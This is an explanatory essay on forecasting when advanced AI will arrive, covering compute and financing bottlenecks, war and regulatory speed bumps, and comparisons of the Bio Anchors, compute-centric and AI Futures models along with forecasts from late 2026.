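The industry as a whole is growing more slowly. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6-fold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

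The leading companies can outgrow the industry only by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% and grow 4-fold a year while the world's total triples, which would give them around 80% within five years. If the total grows only 2.6-fold a year, as it recently did, they would need all the world's AI compute in less than four years. After that, continuing to grow 4-fold a year would require the world's spending on AI chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double every year.

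If spending stopped rising, compute growth would slow gradually. Suppose the world's compute has just tripled in a year and spending then stays flat. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, total compute still grows 1.9-fold in the next year and 1.6-fold in the year after. The largest training runs could grow faster than total compute for a while, because in 2025 each used only about 2.5% of installed capacity.

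Research may run short of chips sooner because customers compete for them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the number of tokens the world's chips could serve was growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand was growing about 10-fold. When demand outgrows supply, a company can earn more by moving chips from experiments to customers. A popular product could therefore act as a speed bump, at least until the extra revenue pays for new chips.

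Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit, so making more processors would not be enough to make more chips. Forecasts should also account for the supply of AI labour growing faster than operation counts suggest. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

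Electricity is a more local problem. The world's AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier, and reportedly expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Reaching 12 would mean growing 2.5-fold a year, which is slower than before but still very fast. Developers can also spread their work over several sites, as *AI in 2030* expects them to. Power shortages will probably delay particular data centres, but they don't look like a firm limit on compute this decade.

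Money looked plentiful until the autumn. In August, Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion programme that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on $24 billion of the debt because the chip designer Broadcom promised to cover most losses if Anthropic stopped paying. They charged 8.5% on a smaller portion without that promise. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit.

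Share prices then became less reassuring. In late November, Anthropic's shares briefly fell below their IPO price of $83, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. They had recovered to almost $99 by the end of the month. The large cloud companies were also relying more on outside money, because their capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

Higher interest rates alone wouldn't stop the building. If Anthropic had to pay 8.5% on the $24 billion as well, it would cost $660 million more a year, less than 2% of what it now spends on compute. The danger is that lenders refuse to lend at all, or that guarantors such as Broadcom become unwilling to take the risk. Even then, the effect would take time to appear, because lenders had already committed the money for Anthropic's chips and expected to pay out about $24 billion of it by summer 2027, as the hardware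 arrived. A loss of confidence in late 2026 would mostly reduce the compute available in 2028 and later, which matters much more for a ten-year forecast than for a two-year one.

### Conflict over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would be a far more abrupt speed bump. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) gave a 30% chance that war would derail progress by 2043. Their main example was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and they pointed out that the resulting sanctions could shut down most AI chip production even without a wider war.

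A 30% risk of war spread evenly over 20 years is about 1.8% a year, or roughly 7% over 4 years and 25% over 16. A forecaster who expects AI to arrive late therefore has to allow for a greater risk of war, which lengthens the late tail of the forecast further.

Existing chips would keep running. If the war stopped compute from growing but software continued to improve 3-fold a year, the milestone four years away in the earlier example would take about nine years, a five-year delay. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, better methods require ever more compute, so software progress would also slow towards zero and progress towards the milestone would nearly halt.

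### Legal and voluntary limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes slowing AI down through legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving AI. As a first step, Parekh reports, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

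The length of the wait matters a great deal. Suppose a company produces a better model every 90 days and makes no progress while it waits. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 104 days and lowers the pace by 13%. A 90-day wait halves the pace. These slowdowns are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

Another proposal would limit the compute used for capabilities research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that companies disclose how they use their chips, let independent auditors check the figures, and move compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Their example company uses 64% of its compute for this research,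 so the cap would cut that compute to less than a quarter of its former amount. If the company's total compute grows 4-fold a year, 15% of the total will equal the old amount about a year later. A fixed cap therefore works like a one-year pause, and a longer delay would require lowering the cap over time.

OpenAI's Pachocki has suggested limits on pretraining loss that a company would not cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea, but such a limit would still let companies keep improving their models through reinforcement learning.

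Critics think these measures are far too small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very low would take many years of slowdown. That is much longer than the US lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) is less worried about the lead because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

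Limits on AI development affect a timeline mainly if they hold when they become hard to keep. Anthropic can reverse a voluntary delay whenever it likes, and the incentive to be first grows as advanced AI gets closer. Alarm about AI also grows, so disinclination and the race are likely to strengthen together. This makes the pace in the last few years before arrival especially hard to predict.

### Multiplying many conditions

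Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combined obstacles of all these kinds into one probability that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work by 2043, at or below the cost of human labor. They listed ten steps that would all have to happen and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---:|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
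| Running AI costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The probabilities multiply to 0.4%. The last five rows, which are speed bumps in Muehlhauser and Salamon's sense, multiply to 38%, so they lower the estimate by less than a factor of three. The software, hardware and robot rows account for most of the reduction.

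The usual objection is that the method treats linked steps as independent. Suppose AI is equally likely to be an easy problem or a hard one, and each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and 30% if it is hard. Each step then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying the ten chances together gives 0.6%. The correct answer is about 17%, because the steps tend to succeed together if the problem is easy. The method gives the right result only if the forecaster raises the estimate after each success, to 75% for the second step, 84% for the third and almost 90% for the last.

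Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this and say they are "innocent" of the mistake. They adjusted their numbers by assuming that a world on its way to advanced AI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does, and would also face more regulation and a higher risk of war.

Even so, the estimates for at least two of the steps seem too independent of each other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that manufacturing will be easy if AI needs only about 100,000 silicon wafers. AI would most likely get below $25 an hour by needing far less compute than they expected, and in that case it wouldn't need many wafers either. If the cost step succeeds, which they put at 16%, then 46% seems too low for the step on chips and power.

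The 16% now looks too low. It rests on an estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least a million times Moravec's figure. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, the agents that far outperformed two human researchers cost about $22.50 per hour of work. But the agents did one narrow kind of work with a clear score, so the result doesn't show that the step has succeeded for nearly all tasks.

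Suppose a forecaster assigns a 90% probability each to cheap running costs and to enough chips and power. With the other estimates unchanged, the result rises elevenfold to 4.4%. Also raising the two software steps to 90% and 80% brings it to 13%. If the forecast covers only intellectual work, the robot step is no longer needed and the result rises to 22%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had warned that readers would find it difficult to get above 10%.

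A list of hurdles also accounts poorly for timing. If AI would otherwise arrive in 2032, a war in 2038 comes too late to prevent it, and even after a five-year delay it would arrive six years before the deadline. If AI would otherwise arrive in 2042, even a short delay counts as failure. The chance of avoiding derailment should therefore be higher when the earlier steps succeed sooner, but the method gives it a single value. A table of arrival dates like the one for the 4-, 8- and 16-year cases avoids this problem, because it shows how many years each event delays or speeds up AI's arrival.

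## How forecasting models handle these uncertainties

Forecasting arrival dates requires an estimate of how much work is left, and the earlier example used invented figures of 4, 8 and 16 years. Three influential models measure that work in effective compute. They estimate how much effective compute an ability requires and when developers will have it, but they differ in their assumptions about what makes software improve.

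| | Biological anchors (2020) | Compute-centric model (2023) | AI Futures Model (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Spending on training and the price of compute | Compute for training, experiments and AI workers | The leading company's compute, divided among the same uses |
| Software | Improves at a set rate | Improves with research effort | Improves with research effort |
| Research labour | None | People and AI, in software and hardware research | People and AI, in software research only |
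| Target | Comparisons with biology | Comparisons with biology | Trends in AI's help to engineers, revenue and task length |

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system, using comparisons with biology. One starts from the human brain, and another counts the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. Giving each comparison a weight produces a range of possible targets.
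2. Project how much compute developers will be able to afford, from trends in spending and prices.
3. Multiply by the expected gain in software efficiency, and find the year when the total passes each target.

The median Bio Anchors forecast was about 2050. The model's comparisons with biology drew much of the criticism, but Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that keeping only one of them, a human brain working on tasks that take hours to days, barely changes the result.

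The estimate of software progress mattered far more, and Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She expected slower progress towards transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for something nobody has built, so she assumed about 1.3-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten puts the actual rate at 3-fold a year.

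Astral Codex Ten compares expected growth in effective compute of 3.6-fold a year with actual growth of 10.7-fold. Software accounts for about three-quarters of that error on a logarithmic scale. At constant rates, progress expected to take 30 years would take 16 at the actual pace, which would move a 2050 median to about 2036. Correcting software alone would move it to about 2038. Cotra shortened her own median to 2040 in 2022. In November 2026, she wrote that METR's findings at Anthropic, taken naively, pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

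The model also gave too little probability to early dates, with less than a 10% chance of AI arriving by the date that is now a typical median. It had a wide range of targets, but Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that it used single values for software progress and the fall in compute prices.

Cotra considered missing ideas, distinguishing steady gains in efficiency from a breakthrough that makes an impossibly expensive system feasible to train. Yudkowsky objected that a new approach to AI wouldn't fit into a model of this kind. He also thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Existing methods produced results sooner than the model predicted, so that part of his argument hasn't really been tested.

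### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model keeps Cotra's way of setting the target and adds AI's contribution to research. It divides software and hardware research into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of these tasks, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers enter their own values for important inputs, such as the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. If the gap were 1,000-fold and effective compute grew 12-fold a year, crossing it would take 2.8 years without help from AI. The model shortens that time according to how much AI speeds up research along the way.

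Astral Codex Ten says adding this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Replacing the assumed growth rates with measured ones, as John Crox did in a 2025 review, then moved it to 2030. Correcting the growth rates therefore mattered at least as much as including the feedback. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives slightly different dates, with an original forecast of 2040 and medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s after similar updates.

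### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has built the most detailed of the three models. It predicts when AI will reach several milestones:

- An Automated Coder is good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher makes all the company's human researchers unnecessary.
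- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can equal or beat the best human specialists in almost any kind of intellectual work.

Between the first two milestones, AI has to acquire "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the model, this is the main way around a compute bottleneck, because better taste gets more progress out of each experiment. Faster coding helps less and less once experiments have to wait for chips.

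METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reports the AI Futures Model's median assumption about how easily labour can replace compute. That assumption corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.87, within the range Davidson chose. With equal weights on the two inputs, unlimited labour could raise research effort about 100-fold.

The group's earlier model, published with *AI 2027*, left out experiment compute. Including it delayed the median date for superhuman coding by about a year, and assuming slower growth in compute and staff added another. Assuming AI has less effect on research before it can do all the coding added two more years, and other updated estimates added one.

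The forecasters draw values for each input at random from a range, which produces a distribution of dates, and then adjust the result by judgement. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages.

The first version of the model set its target by extrapolating METR's time horizon. Kwa found that one input, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

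The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs as an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in about May 2028. The answer is fairly sensitive to two of the inputs:

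- If the doubling time is 3.5 months, it arrives about six months earlier.
- If the uplift in August was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered something like a lower bound, it arrives almost two years later.
- If an Automated Coder requires an uplift of 32 instead of 20, it arrives less than four months later.

The group's forecasts changed several times in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Kokotajlo still gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), written after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

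They took METR's report to mean that AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the group's, the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched it, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Requiring the simulations to also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave later dates, and simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

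Filtering simulations in this way assumes that the measurement is correct. Suppose the model's 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 was correct, and that an investigation would produce an estimate of about 1.7 half the time if the speed-up was that large and a tenth of the time if it wasn't. After such an estimate, the chance would still be only about 17%. The forecasters evidently trust the measurement more than their model, and they may well be right, but a result this unexpected is also a reason to doubt the filtered model's dates.

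### If compute stops growing

The models treat software differently, and this matters most if compute stops growing. Suppose an ability needs a 10,000-fold gain in effective compute. The table shows how long that takes at two initial rates of software progress.

| | Software starts at 3-fold a year | Software starts at 10-fold a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compute grows 4-fold a year | 3.7 years | 2.5 years |
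| Compute stops growing, software doesn't slow | 8.4 years | 4.0 years |
| Compute and total research effort both stop growing | 180 years | 86 years |

The first two rows assume constant software progress. The last row uses the research equation with φ at 0.5, so progress is a hundred times slower by the time software is 10,000 times as efficient.

The second row is disputed because it requires research effort to keep growing without more chips. For software efficiency to triple each year, effort has to grow about 1.7-fold a year to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1 and they have equal weights, labour has to triple every year. AI could just about supply that labour, because tripling software efficiency lets the same chips run three times as many AI researchers. But any penalty for working in parallel would slow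 progress.

With an elasticity of 0.71, as in manufacturing, research effort can rise at most sixfold. The original pace could then last little more than three years, and software would be only about 36 times as efficient by then. If better software also reduced the compute that experiments need, as Davidson expects, progress could continue for much longer or even accelerate.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the Anthropic findings rule out the strictest version of the bottleneck, because extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress. He still thinks a compute shortage could slow progress later. The findings made him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating.

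If compute keeps growing, forecasters may not need to settle this question. In Kwa's model, which has 8 inputs compared with the AI Futures Model's 33, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The model predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in 2032. Changing the relative importance of labour and compute hardly affects that date, because both are growing fast. The date depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much automation each gain in ability brings.

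### Team size and central coordination

None of the three models represents the possibility that a small group finds the decisive idea. Cotra's model does not include researchers, and the other two represent them mainly as a quantity of labour.

The AI Futures Model allows for differences in skill, but it uses the average across the company. Its forecasters assume that top researchers get roughly four times as much value from an experiment as median ones. If 3 of 1,000 researchers are four times as good as the rest, losing them lowers the average by less than 1%. The loss to the company could be far greater if those three choose the direction for everyone else.

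The model also doesn't estimate the chance that a government will merge AI companies. It follows a single leading company, so a user could represent a merger by increasing that company's compute and staff. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026, but according to the August update, this doesn't seem to have happened.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model that predicts human-level AI in 2034 with its median inputs, comes closest to modeling central coordination. It assumes that one benevolent planner divides the whole economy's output between consumption and investment, including investment in AI. Assuming such a planner is a standard way to solve an economic model. *GATE* leaves out duplicated research, trade secrets and races between companies, so comparing one project with several would require a different model.

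Leaving out a national project probably doesn't move the median much, since pooling the existing chips would add only about a year of compute growth. Leaving out small groups has more effect on the tails. If Byrnes is right about a simple learning algorithm, somebody could find it long before any of these models projects that there will be enough effective compute, or decades after the compute is available.

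The forecasters make up for some of this with manual adjustments, which are sensible but are still guesses. In December 2025, Lifland moved the date by which he was 90% confident of an Automated Coder from 2062 to 2085, and Kokotajlo widened his forecast in both directions.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Recent forecasts are closer together than earlier ones, although they concern different abilities. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives a 65% chance that "Minimal AGI", his term for AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, will arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). His co-founder Demis Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Hassabis has suggested testing whether an AI trained only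 on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the AI Futures group's dates are possible but too early. Tadepalli (2026) is more sceptical of them in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*.

| Forecaster | Ability | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
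| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Tadepalli | Superintelligence, including Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Unlikely in 2027 |
| METR (February) | AI that does 99% of AI research and development | Median of 2032 |

The AI Futures group assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its numbers don't account for legal and voluntary limits that could delay the actual date.

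Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Expert forecasters and AI researchers had expected too little progress, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. Events the leaders predicted within 6 months tended to take 6 to 18 months. This is a good reason to take short timelines seriously, but 18 months is a short record for judging forecasts of AI that can do nearly everything.

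Tadepalli mainly objects that automating AI research may not quickly produce AI that outperforms experts in every other field. Other fields may need data that is slow to collect, and METR's report covers only AI research. He also thinks Anthropic probably gave its more productive researchers extra compute for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

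He also doubts that AI has made each researcher many times faster. OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would give up to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff, which Tadepalli calculates equals each person working about 1.3 times as fast. This is useful evidence against the 12-fold gains that Anthropic's staff reported, but it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

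Results on real work give another reason for caution. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at the length of tasks that AI completes inside companies 80% of the time, and compares it with estimates extrapolated from METR's tests. The extrapolated figures are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If task length doubles every 131 days, a 33-fold gap is equivalent to about 22 months of progress, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. The gap is a serious problem for forecasts that rely on time horizons, but a smaller one for the AI Futures group's current forecast, which relies more on how much AI speeds up the people using it.
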